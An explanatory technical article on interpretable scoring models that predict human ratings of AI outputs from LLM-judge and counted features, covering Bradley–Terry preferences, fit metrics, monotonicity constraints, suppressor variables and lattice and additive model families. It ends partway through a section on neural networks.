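# Interpretable scoring models with calibrated uncertainty for judging AI outputs

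## How a scoring model turns features into a predicted human judgement

A scoring model takes a short list of numbers measured on an AI output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a translation, and predicts how a person would judge that output. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a system, pick the best of several candidate answers and train new systems, because their systems produce far more text than people can read. A scoring model with few inputs can also be simple enough for a person to inspect. Two further questions are whether people can constrain the model so that they know in advance how it will behave, and whether its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

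The scoring model's inputs are numbers called features. Each feature imperfectly measures a criterion, which is a named quality that an AI output should have, such as correctness or clarity. A rubric is a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. The evaluator consists of the scoring model and the method used to measure its features.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to recover a deleted file, and the chatbot replies in 200 words. The evaluator first measures the reply. It sends the question, the reply and a rubric to an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system that runs chatbots) prompted to score an output. The judge returns 5 out of 5 for correctness and 3 out of 5 for clarity. A few lines of code count the words. The scoring model then receives these three numbers and nothing else. An invented but typical one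 might be:

predicted rating = 0.5 + 0.75 × correctness + 0.25 × clarity − 0.25 × length in hundreds of words

For this reply the sum is 0.5 + 3.75 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 4.5. If a person rates the reply 4, the prediction is half a point too high. Normally a fitting procedure sets the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the ratings people gave to earlier outputs.

The arithmetic is simple, but the model's only information about the reply is three numbers. If the recommended command would wipe the user's disk and the LLM judge overlooked this, no choice of weights can recover what it missed.

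### What the features are

LLM judge scores are the most common kind of feature. Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every score the rubric allows. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) points out that two judges can both output 4 while one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. The evaluator can pass on the most probable score (a hard score), the probability-weighted average (a soft score) or all the answer probabilities, as separate features. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the scores 3, 4 and 5, the hard score is 4 and the soft score is 4.3. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) feeds the answer probabilities for nine rubric questions into a small neural network.

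Liu and colleagues compared these choices in 30 combinations of dataset and judge model. Soft scores tracked human ratings better than hard scores in most combinations. Each of the five score ranges they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best at least once, but none did so consistently. A "clarity score" therefore has a definite meaning only for a particular judge model, prompt and scale, and changing any of these changes the feature even if its name stays the same.

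Counted properties, such as length, number of citations, spelling errors, and whether a piece of code runs, form the other large group of features. They take almost no effort to measure and give the same result every time. However, they are often only loosely related to quality. Length in particular has long predicted human scores, for reasons that may have little to do with how good the output is.

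### Ratings, preferences and the Bradley–Terry formula

People supply judgements as ratings or pairwise preferences. A rating places one output on a scale. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, has helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) uses it together with summaries that people rated from 1 to 7. A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. People don't have to decide what a 4 means when they choose between answers, but their choice doesn't record how good either answer was, and both may have been poor.

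With ratings, the scoring model can predict the number directly. Preferences need a link between scores and choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p(i) and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual rewriting with unbounded scores, p(i) = exp(s(i)), which turns the formula into

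P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A score learned from preferences therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3.1 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends testing such models on unseen comparisons, on calibration (whether their probabilities match observed frequencies) and on their effects in use, without treating the raw score as an absolute measure.

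If the score is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two answers' scores is the same weighted sum of the differences between their features. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs and the person's choice of answer as the output. A feature with the same value in both answers has no effect on the prediction.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula. Preferences must be transitive and determined by a single score for each output, and the probability of preferring one output to another must depend only on the difference in their scores. Judgements of different pairs must also be independent, with no effects from who did the judging. Real judgements often violate these assumptions. If half of an audience likes short answers and half likes long ones, the model will put the probability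 of preferring a short answer to a long one near 0.5, as it would for an audience that did not care about length.

How much this matters depends on the use. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Bradley–Terry is not a necessary choice for improving a language model, because the scores need only rank the answers correctly. That seems right for picking the best of several candidates. It does not apply to an evaluator that reports its uncertainty, because users rely on the probability itself.

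### Measuring how well the predictions fit

The table applies the formula above to five invented answers and adds the overall score an LLM judge might give when asked directly. The file-recovery reply is answer D.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Length (hundreds of words) | Human rating | Scoring model | LLM judge, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
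| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared misses. The scoring model misses by half a point four times and is exactly right once, so its mean squared error is (4 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.2. The judge misses by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives 10 / 5 = 2.0. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Many papers report the square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the ratings.

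R-squared compares this error with the error from always predicting the average human rating, here 3. That constant prediction has a mean squared error of 2.0, the same as the judge's. R-squared is one minus the ratio of the two errors, which gives 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.90 for the scoring model and 1 − 2.0/2.0 = 0 for the judge. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions are less accurate than the constant one.

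Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of their level and spread. The two columns are nearly tied, at 0.950 for the scoring model and 0.945 for the judge. (Spearman correlation, common in this literature, uses ranks instead of values.) The judge puts the answers in nearly the right order but scores the bad ones far too high. A straight-line correction of its scores, fitted to the human ratings, would raise its R-squared from 0 to 0.89.

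In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the consensus of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but it gave higher scores to outputs from two model families. Its average score was 3.85 for GPT-family outputs, compared with 3.52 from people, and 3.56 for Claude-family outputs, compared with 3.40 from people. Subtracting the same constant from every score would not fully correct this, because the excess is about twice as large for the GPT family.

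### A single judge, a neural reward model, or a list of features

The simplest alternative is to ask one LLM judge for an overall score. This needs no human training data, the judge can explain its score in writing, and adding a criterion takes only one more sentence in the prompt. It can work well. In a human check of 170 cases, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that over 94% of human ratings were within one point of the judge's score on a five-point scale. This is a lenient test, though, because a judge that always answers 3 would be within one point of every human rating of 2, 3 or 4.

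Other results are much worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models score 300 responses from 0 to 100. The models' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, and were 23 and 9.5 points too high. Both models still gave the identical score three times running for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, which shows that repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. The judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and graded the output of an even weaker model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

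Sahoo and colleagues attribute the problem to training, because a language model that learns to predict text does not learn how raters in a particular field use a particular scale. They leave the judge unchanged and fit a regression to its output. Combining several judges also helps. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports an R-squared of 0.353 for the best single judge, 0.498 for the plain average of ten, and higher values for learned combinations. A regression is not necessarily interpretable, however. Sahoo and colleagues' version uses a numerical encoding of the judge's whole rationale, and nobody can tell what each of its hundreds of coordinates means.

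A neural reward model does not use named features. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number and train the whole network on preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. The model reads the full text, so it can in principle respond to anything in it, including the disk-wiping command. It can also respond to things that nobody intended, and *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes such models as black boxes prone to unintended biases.

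Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. For the feature-based model, they had a language model score each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. They then added length and fitted a logistic regression on the differences between answers, so the entire scoring model had 14 coefficients. The neural preference model was built on Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters that was also one of the two feature scorers. Each model picked the best of 16 candidate answers, and the researchers measured how often its pick beat a random candidate. On a dataset of assistant conversations, the feature-based model won 74% of the time with Flan-T5 scoring the features and 81% with GPT-3.5, against 59% for the neural model. On a second dataset, from online question forums, the two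 designs that used Flan-T5 were hardly distinguishable (58% and 56%, with standard errors of about 4 points).

Claude 2 decided the winner of each contest, with no human judges, and every model in the experiment is now old. The result is best taken as a sign that a short list of features can be used without losing much accuracy. Later work reduces the labour of writing the list. *Dataset Featurization* extracts features automatically and matches the hand-written set with the same number of features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) derives features from the reasons an LLM judge gives for its choices, so that the overall verdict is a sum of named feature scores.

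### Where the approach comes from

The idea is older than language models that can hold a conversation. In 1997, at AT&T Labs, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, wanted to compare telephone-style dialogue systems, for instance two that gave out train times. One system might complete more requests while the other was quicker, and nobody had a principled way of trading one against the other. Their answer was to let user satisfaction set the exchange rate:

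performance = α × N(task success) − the sum of w(i) × N(cost i)

Costs include the number of utterances and the number of repairs after a misunderstanding. N rescales each measure to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that the weights are comparable. Linear regression on satisfaction ratings gives α and the w(i). In a worked example with 16 hypothetical users, the weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, and together the two measures accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. System A succeeded more often, but system B scored higher because it needed far fewer repairs. The number of utterances was dropped from the formula because it correlated at 0.91 with repairs and added almost nothing to the prediction.

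The 92% figure was calculated on made-up data, so it is weak evidence for the method. The paper's cautions have held up better. It treats the additive form as an assumption that future data might overturn, and it advises researchers to be careful about applying fitted weights to other systems or tasks. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) still counts PARADISE as a common baseline but adds that practitioners now use it much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

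Essay grading was the other precedent. The Educational Testing Service, which runs large American examinations, had been scoring essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. The early version chose 8 to 12 features out of about 50 separately for each essay topic. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, objected that with so many overlapping features, the same property could raise the score on one topic and lower it on another. They instead used a weighted average of ten fixed features, covering error rates, organisation, development and vocabulary. They also let experts set the weights, or limit them so that none had the opposite sign to the one expected. Such limits are an early form of the monotone constraint, under which a better score on a criterion never lowers the result. Across more than 25,000 essays on 64 topics, scores from a single set of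 weights agreed with human graders' scores about as well as scores from weights fitted to each topic.

Their data also show that agreement with human graders can be a misleading goal. In an earlier paper on the same system, *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004), Attali and Burstein found that the number of words in an essay correlated with the average human score at between 0.71 and 0.83, higher than any other feature. A program that only counted words would come close to the agreement between two human graders, yet as they remark in the 2006 paper, such a system is clearly not valid. Inconsistency in a grader's scores also limits how closely any program can match them.

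### Three properties and two conditions

A good scoring model should agree with human judgements in both level and order. It should be interpretable, meaning that people can predict which way the score will move when a feature changes. Its uncertainty should also be calibrated, so that when it gives a 70% chance that people will prefer one answer, they do so in about 70% of such cases.

All three may depend on two conditions that are easy to overlook while the model is doing well: the list of features stays fixed, and the data cover the combinations of features the model will meet. If "safety" is added to the three features in the toy example, the old answers have no safety scores from which to learn a weight, and the weight on correctness may have to change because the two features overlap. The toy table also has no answer with a correctness score of 5 and a clarity score of 1. The formula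 still returns a rating of 4.0 for such an answer at 200 words, but the rating doesn't show whether the data included a thousand similar cases or none.

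## What it means for a score never to fall when a criterion improves

The formula that scored the file-recovery reply adds 0.75 points for each extra point of correctness, however clear or long the answer is, so a reader can see that a higher correctness score can't lower the prediction. Statisticians call this property monotonicity, and developers can also impose it on models too complicated to check by eye.

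### The definition

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) defines the property by comparing pairs of inputs. A scoring model f is monotone in feature d if f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever two lists of features, x and x′, differ only in feature d and x′ has the higher value. The inequality allows ties, so a model that ignores the feature also meets the definition. For a feature such as the number of spelling errors, where fewer is better, the developer reverses the inequality.

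In a weighted sum, the condition is simply that the feature's weight is not negative. When features interact, it has to hold at every value of the others. Suppose correctness c and clarity k both run from 0 to 1, and the model is

predicted rating = 1 + 3c + k − 1.5ck

Going from no clarity to full clarity adds 1 − 1.5c to the score, which is a gain of 1 point for a wholly wrong answer and a loss of 0.5 for a wholly correct one. The model is therefore not monotone in clarity, even though the weight on k is positive. It is monotone in correctness, because going from wholly wrong to wholly correct adds 3 − 1.5k, which is never below 1.5. For formulas of this form, Gupta and colleagues reduce the check to four inequalities, which require each feature's own weight to be at least zero both by itself and after the interaction weight is added to it.

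Developers often want the guarantee for only some features, a property called partial monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) requires that raising the constrained features never lowers the output while the other features stay the same. One of its examples constrains 4 of 13 features. If several constrained features change at once, the guarantee applies only when none of them gets worse. If one answer is more correct and another is clearer, the constraint doesn't determine which should score higher.

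The guarantee applies only when all other features stay the same, and real revisions usually change several at once. If a revision raises correctness by one point and adds 400 words, the file-recovery formula adds 0.75 for correctness and subtracts 1 for length, so the more correct answer scores lower. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) shows that a group with higher values of a constrained feature can also have a lower average score, because the groups may differ in their other features.

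### Two other properties with the same name

Some researchers use "monotonicity" for the way a model responds to new training data. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a broad class of methods that includes Bradley–Terry models. Under mild conditions, adding a person's preference for answer y over answer z to the data, with a very small weight, increases the lead of y's score over z's. This is weaker than what one would expect, which is that y's score rises and z's falls. The score of y can still fall, as it sometimes did after a training step in the paper's experiments with six Llama language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

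*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a weighted sum of two features, an answer's score can fall because it won a comparison. Suppose answer a has features (1, 0) and answer b has (2, 0), so with weights β₁ and β₂ their scores are β₁ and 2β₁. A preference for a over b is evidence for a lower β₁. Lowering β₁ by 0.1 reduces a's score by 0.1 and b's by 0.2. This raises a relative to b, but lowers it relative to an answer c with features (0, 1), whose score has not changed. A weighted sum always moves in one direction as a feature rises, so monotonicity in the features does not guarantee monotonicity in the data.

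Fageot and colleagues regard this as a defect, since people who notice it may stop reporting their preferences honestly. Whether it is a defect depends on the feature. If the feature counts spelling errors, the person preferred an answer with one error to an answer with two, so it is reasonable to infer that c, which has none, deserves a better relative position. Giving each answer a free score of its own, in addition to its features, can restore the guarantee. Without that score, the guarantee rarely held for randomly generated features when answers far outnumbered features, as they usually do for a scoring model with a short list of features.

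*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves for its model that a new rating raises an item's estimated score, relative to a learned baseline, only if the rating is higher than the item's expected rating under the model. For example, if an answer's expected rating is 4.5, a rating of 4 lowers its estimated score.

A correction to a finished score can also be monotonic, meaning that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises. Examples are the straight-line correction of the LLM judge's scores in the toy table and the more flexible curve that isotonic recalibration fits. Such a correction changes the level of the scores but never reverses the order of two outputs, so it can't repair a model that ranks a more correct answer below a less correct one.

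### The case for the constraint

Flexible models easily violate monotonicity in their features unless constrained. Wang and Gupta trained several models that used undergraduate grade average and law school admission test score to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. Even with 19,064 training examples, their neural network gave students with a test score of 15 a better chance of passing if their grade average was 2.7 than if it was 3.5. Test accuracy didn't reveal which models penalised good grades. It was 94.97% for an additive model with monotone constraints on both features, 94.89% for both the same model without constraints and the neural network, and 94.80% for a model made of decision trees.

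Wang and Gupta suspect overfitting in regions with few students, but point out that clean data could also produce such a dip. For example, if one large university gave every student a grade of 2.7, that grade would mean something different from the grades just above and below it.

The argument for applying the constraint to AI outputs has three premises:

1. More of the criterion makes an output better.
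2. The people whose judgements the model predicts reward outputs for having more of it.
3. The measured feature rises with the criterion.

All three must hold with the other features fixed. If they do, any fall in the fitted model's score as the criterion improves is an error, and the constraint removes it. Gupta and colleagues report no loss of accuracy in their case studies where monotonicity was a good assumption. The argument is strong for correctness but much weaker for many other properties developers measure.

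### When more is not better

Length, hedging and formality usually have a best value in the middle. An answer with no hedging overstates what its author knows, and one that hedges every sentence is useless. Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words receive ratings of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2. The best-fitting curve that never falls predicts 2 for the shortest answer and 3.75 for all the others, with an R-squared of 0.34. The best-fitting curve that never rises fits equally badly.

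One remedy is to replace length with an ideal-point feature, the distance from the best length. With an ideal of 300 words, the distances are 200, 100, 0, 100 and 200, and the ratings never rise as the distance grows. A monotone curve now fits all five ratings exactly.

However, the developer has to know the ideal. If they set it at 200 words in this example, R-squared drops to 0.35, hardly better than with no re-encoding. A safer approach uses two features, the shortfall below the ideal and the excess above it, and requires that an increase in either never raises the score. With the same mistaken ideal, this version reaches 0.93 because each side can have its own curve. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) shows more generally that an increasing part and a decreasing part can together replace a non-monotone feature, though this adds one feature.

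The ideal length may have to depend on the prompt, since a request for a capital city needs a much shorter answer than a request for an essay. Citations improve a research report but spoil a poem, so whether they should raise or lower the score depends on the kind of text. The developer can leave the citation count unconstrained and keep the guarantee for the other features. They can also count citations only where the task calls for sources, or use an LLM judge to assess whether the sourcing suits the task. A monotone constraint on either of these new features is plausible, but the difficult decision then depends on the rule that classifies tasks or on the judge, and reading the scoring model won't reveal mistakes made there.

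### When people do not reward the criterion

Human raters don't always reward improvement on a good criterion. Raters who can't check a technical claim may prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful correct one. In an illustration by Wang and Gupta, a model uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly people will score their job application. Older candidates receive lower scores because of age discrimination, so a model that fits the scores well penalises long experience.

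A monotone constraint makes that model worse at predicting the raters and, in most people's view, better at judging applications. Wang and Gupta defend the constraint as an ethical rule, "do not penalize good attributes", and accept that it may reduce accuracy when the test data contain the same bias. In their three experiments on real data, the constraint barely changed accuracy. The developer of a scoring model has to decide whether it should predict what people will say or apply a standard that people sometimes fail to meet. The developer should also state which aim they chose, because the same error figure means different things in the two cases.

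Fitting the model once without the constraint helps show which situation applies. A dip is probably noise if the region has only a handful of cases, but if it persists across thousands, at least one of the premises is false and a constraint would only hide the problem.

### When the feature does not follow the criterion

An LLM judge's correctness score rises with correctness only as far as the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would make the same mistake themselves. Judges therefore overestimate the accuracy of weaker models and underestimate the accuracy of stronger ones. Once the answers are better than the judge's own, making them more correct may lower their score.

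A feature can also rise while the criterion stays the same. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used answers to which GPT-4 had added either a fake citation or decoration such as emojis, without changing the meaning. The average score from a panel of LLM judges, on a scale from 1 to 10, moved by 0.33 points for the fake citations and 0.51 points for the decoration.

These are failures of a single measurement. A less obvious problem arises when every feature does rise with quality on average.

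### Two judges with a shared bias

Let q be the true quality of an answer and b a bias that two LLM judges share, such as a liking for polished formatting. Treat q and b as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the human judgement equal q. The judges return

J₁ = q + b

J₂ = 0.5q + b

Both scores correlate positively with quality, J₁ at 0.71 and J₂ at 0.45. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the bias and leaves 0.5q, so

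q = 2(J₁ − J₂)

exactly. The best model has an R-squared of 1 and a weight of −2 on a judge whose scores rise with quality.

A monotone model can't use this formula. If neither weight may be negative, the best choice is to ignore judge two and predict J₁/2, which gives an R-squared of 0.5. Averaging the two judges and rescaling the result gives only 0.36. Two answers show why the constraint costs so much:

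| Answer | Quality q | Bias b | J₁ | J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judge one gives F and G the same score. Judge two scores G higher, so a monotone model must score G at least as high as F, although F is the better answer. For a given J₁, a higher J₂ indicates more bias and less quality. Curved functions therefore don't help either. If q and b follow normal distributions, no monotone function of the two scores predicts better than J₁/2. The premise that features rise with the criterion holds for each judge separately but fails when the other judge's score is held fixed.

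Statisticians call a feature like J₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces the term to work by Horst in 1941. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which one feature is the signal plus a disturbance and the other is only the disturbance. The second feature contains no information about the signal, yet its best weight is −1. The negative weight on length in the file-recovery formula might partly work the same way. If the LLM judge overrates long answers, subtracting points for length corrects that bias, even if people don't mind long answers.

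Physicists see the same effect when they combine measurements. *Regression with strongly correlated data* explains that when a shared error pushes two readings above the true value, an average with positive weights must also be too high. Only a negative weight can move the estimate outside the range of the readings.

### How often this matters

LLM judges often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges. Zhao and colleagues found two shared influences, besides estimated quality, on judges' scores of scientific peer reviews. One correlated positively with review length (0.49) and the other negatively (−0.46), though the researchers don't claim that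 length was the cause.

A shared error is not enough to make a weight negative, however. In a regression with two positively correlated predictors, as an appendix to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) sets out, the weaker one gets a negative weight exactly when

correlation between the predictors > (weaker one's correlation with the outcome) / (stronger one's correlation with the outcome)

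In the two-judge example, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.63. For the two small judges in Tiwari's study, the right side is 0.81, so the correlation between their scores would have to exceed 0.81 to meet the condition. The condition is hardest to meet when the judges are about equally good.

Random noise also shrinks the unconstrained model's advantage. Suppose each judge's score in the example contains independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The best unconstrained model then has an R-squared of 0.50 and the best monotone model 0.44, compared with 1 and 0.5 without noise. When the noise variance reaches 1, the best weight on judge two is zero, and with more noise it is positive. The counterexample proves that the constraint can substantially worsen the fit, but real judges are noisy, so the typical loss of fit is probably much smaller.

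### Whether the correction lasts

The usual reply on behalf of the constraint is that a negative weight relies on the bias staying as it was when the developer fitted the model. This is partly right. The next table keeps both fitted models from the noise-free example and changes the conditions:

| Change after fitting | R-squared of 2(J₁ − J₂) | R-squared of J₁/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
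| Variance of the bias rises from 1 to 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Judge two's sensitivity to the bias rises by half | 0 | 0.5 |
| Judge two's sensitivity to the bias doubles | −3 | 0.5 |

If outputs vary more in the property that misleads the judges, the subtraction still cancels the bias, but the monotone model fails. The subtraction no longer fully cancels the bias if one judge's sensitivity to that property changes relative to the other's. In this example, the monotone model becomes the better one if judge two's sensitivity rises or falls by more than about 35%. A provider's update to one judge model, or a rewritten prompt, could plausibly cause such a change. A negative weight is therefore reasonable when the developer controls both judges and can refit the model, but risky otherwise.

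Developers can also measure the bias directly. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that in a simple model with one quality factor and one bias factor, judge scores alone can't distinguish quality from bias, however many outputs the judges score. Its method rewrites some outputs to change formatting or length while trying to preserve the content, and has the same judges score both versions. The difference between a judge's two scores then shows how that judge responds to the bias. In the two-judge example, a rewrite that raises b by 1 raises both judges' scores by 1, so the difference J₁ − J₂ doesn't change.

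On 12 datasets, with panels of 11 or 20 small open models, Shin and Sala compared their method with the best of several other ways of combining judges. Its average error was 27% lower on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp but only 3% lower on HelpSteer2, and on one dataset of online comments an earlier method was slightly more accurate. The method depends on rewrites that leave quality unchanged, which is harder to ensure when they change length than when they change formatting.

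With such measurements, the developer can keep the constraint by changing the features. If the developer replaces J₂ with the difference J₁ − J₂, the best model is twice the new feature, and it is monotone. Repeating the rewrites after each update to a judge shows whether the subtraction still works. The new feature is harder to explain, since "judge one's score minus judge two's" is not a quality that anyone would put in a rubric, and a better score from judge two can now count against an answer.

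## Families of constrained scoring models

How a developer can guarantee monotonicity depends on the form of the scoring model. Models range from a weighted sum, which a person can read in seconds, to neural networks with hundreds of weights that mean nothing individually. In the formulas below, x₁ to x_D are the D features, and a higher value of each is better.

### Weighted sums and sums of curves

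The simplest option is a linear model with no negative weights:

f(x) = b + a₁x₁ + … + a_D x_D, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The non-negative linear model has D + 1 parameters. Non-negative least squares, a standard procedure, finds the weights that minimise squared error subject to none being negative. A reader can inspect every weight.

An additive model replaces the straight lines with curves:

f(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + … + h_D(x_D)

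An additive model, which sums a constant b and one curve per feature, is monotone exactly when none of the curves falls. Developers usually store a curve as its heights at a few points, with straight lines between them, and require each height to be at least the previous one. A feature with m possible scores then needs m − 1 numbers, since b sets the starting height. The reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, that clarity matters a lot up to a score of 3 and very little above it. One of the learned combinations in the ten-judge study was an additive model. A generalised additive model also passes the sum through a non-decreasing function F, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

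### Where a sum goes wrong

Suppose correctness c and clarity s are each either 0 or 1, and people give the four possible kinds of answer these average ratings:

| Correctness c | Clarity s | Human rating | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

Raters give clarity no points in a wrong answer and two points in a correct one. An additive model has to give clarity the same value in both cases, and the best fit is 0.5 + 2c + s, where c is correctness and s is clarity, so clarity gets one point. This fit is off by 0.5 for every combination of correctness and clarity. Its R-squared is still 0.83, and it never reverses the order of two answers, although it scores a clear wrong answer above an unclear one when raters score them equally. The more serious problem is that the model misleads anyone who reads it, because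 clarity is never worth one point to these raters.

A suitable F corrects the fit by mapping sums of 0.5 and 1.5 to 1, 2.5 to 2, and 3.5 to 4. But the reader then can't tell from clarity's curve alone how much clarity adds to the score, because that also depends on the other terms in the sum.

### Lattices

A lattice stores the ratings themselves, in a table of output values at grid points, and interpolates between them. With two grid points per feature and every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the table has one entry θ for each of the 2^D corners. For two features the interpolation formula is

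f(c, s) = θ₀₀(1 − c)(1 − s) + θ₁₀c(1 − s) + θ₀₁(1 − c)s + θ₁₁cs

With the four human ratings as entries, this simplifies to 1 + c + 2cs, which fits every corner exactly. Gupta and colleagues prove that checking neighbouring entries is enough to establish monotonicity everywhere. If no entry is lower than its neighbour with a lower value of one feature, the interpolated function never falls in that feature. The example requires four comparisons:

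| Change | Inequality | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rises, answer unclear | θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ | 2 ≥ 1 |
| Correctness rises, answer clear | θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁ | 4 ≥ 1 |
| Clarity rises, answer wrong | θ₀₁ ≥ θ₀₀ | 1 ≥ 1 |
| Clarity rises, answer correct | θ₁₁ ≥ θ₁₀ | 4 ≥ 2 |

All four inequalities hold, so the lattice is monotone in both features. They are equivalent to the four inequalities for the weights of a formula with an interaction term, but they compare ratings directly.

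A lattice over D features has 2^D entries and D × 2^(D−1) inequalities, so nine features give 512 entries and 2,304 inequalities. Fitting it is still straightforward, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the entries, f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the interpolation weights. With ratings, the developer minimises the squared error subject to the inequalities. With preferences, the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes θ·(φ(x) − φ(x′)). Both problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

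With only two grid points per feature, the rating changes linearly when a single feature changes. Gupta and colleagues therefore pass each feature through a one-dimensional curve, called a calibrator, before it enters the lattice. A clarity calibrator might convert scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. If no calibrator decreases and the lattice is monotone, the whole model is monotone, but fitting the calibrators and lattice together is a non-convex problem. In case studies with up to 16 features, these models were about as accurate as random forests, which average many decision trees.

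A reader can inspect each calibrator and each table entry. An entry is easy to understand because it is the predicted rating of an output with each feature at either its lowest or highest value. A reader can also compare the tables from before and after retraining to see what changed. But few people will read 512 entries, and many of them describe outputs that rarely occur.

Deep Lattice Networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid one huge table by stacking layers. These include calibrators, small lattices, and linear layers with non-negative weights on the monotone inputs. As *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains, each layer preserves monotonicity, so the whole stack does too. Three lattices with three features each, for example, need only 24 entries for nine features. The design is still in use, for instance in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting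 of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025). However, once a linear layer has mixed the features, the next lattice's entries no longer describe recognisable outputs.

### Isotonic regression in several dimensions

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about shape beyond monotonicity. It gives every combination of features in the data its own value and minimises

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², subject to f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x is at least as high as x′ in every feature

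Here yⱼ is the human rating of output j. If the average ratings obey the constraint, the solution reproduces them. Suppose instead that unclear wrong answers average 1.4 and clear wrong answers average 1.2, with the same number of ratings in each group. Clarity seems to lower the rating, which violates the constraint, so the method pools the two groups and gives both 1.3.

The number of values can grow very large. Three criteria on a four-point scale have 64 combinations, but nine on a five-point scale have 1,953,125. According to Gupta and colleagues, computation generally grows with the fourth power of the number of samples, though merging repeated combinations first makes many practical problems much smaller. A combination that doesn't occur in the data has no value, so the developer needs a separate rule for it. A reader can look up any stored prediction but won't find a weight or curve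 that summarises the effect of a criterion such as clarity.

### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree splits the feature space into regions, called leaves, and gives each a constant value. The example needs three leaves, with a value of 1 for wrong answers, 2 for correct but unclear ones and 4 for correct and clear ones. A tree with one split is easy to constrain, but larger trees require comparing all pairs of leaves. Gradient boosting starts with a constant prediction, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output, and repeats. If every tree is monotone, so is their sum. People can read one small tree, but a sum of a hundred is much harder to follow. The exception is when each tree has only one split, because the sum is then an additive model made of step functions.

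In a neural network, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through an activation function ρ:

h = ρ(Wx + b)

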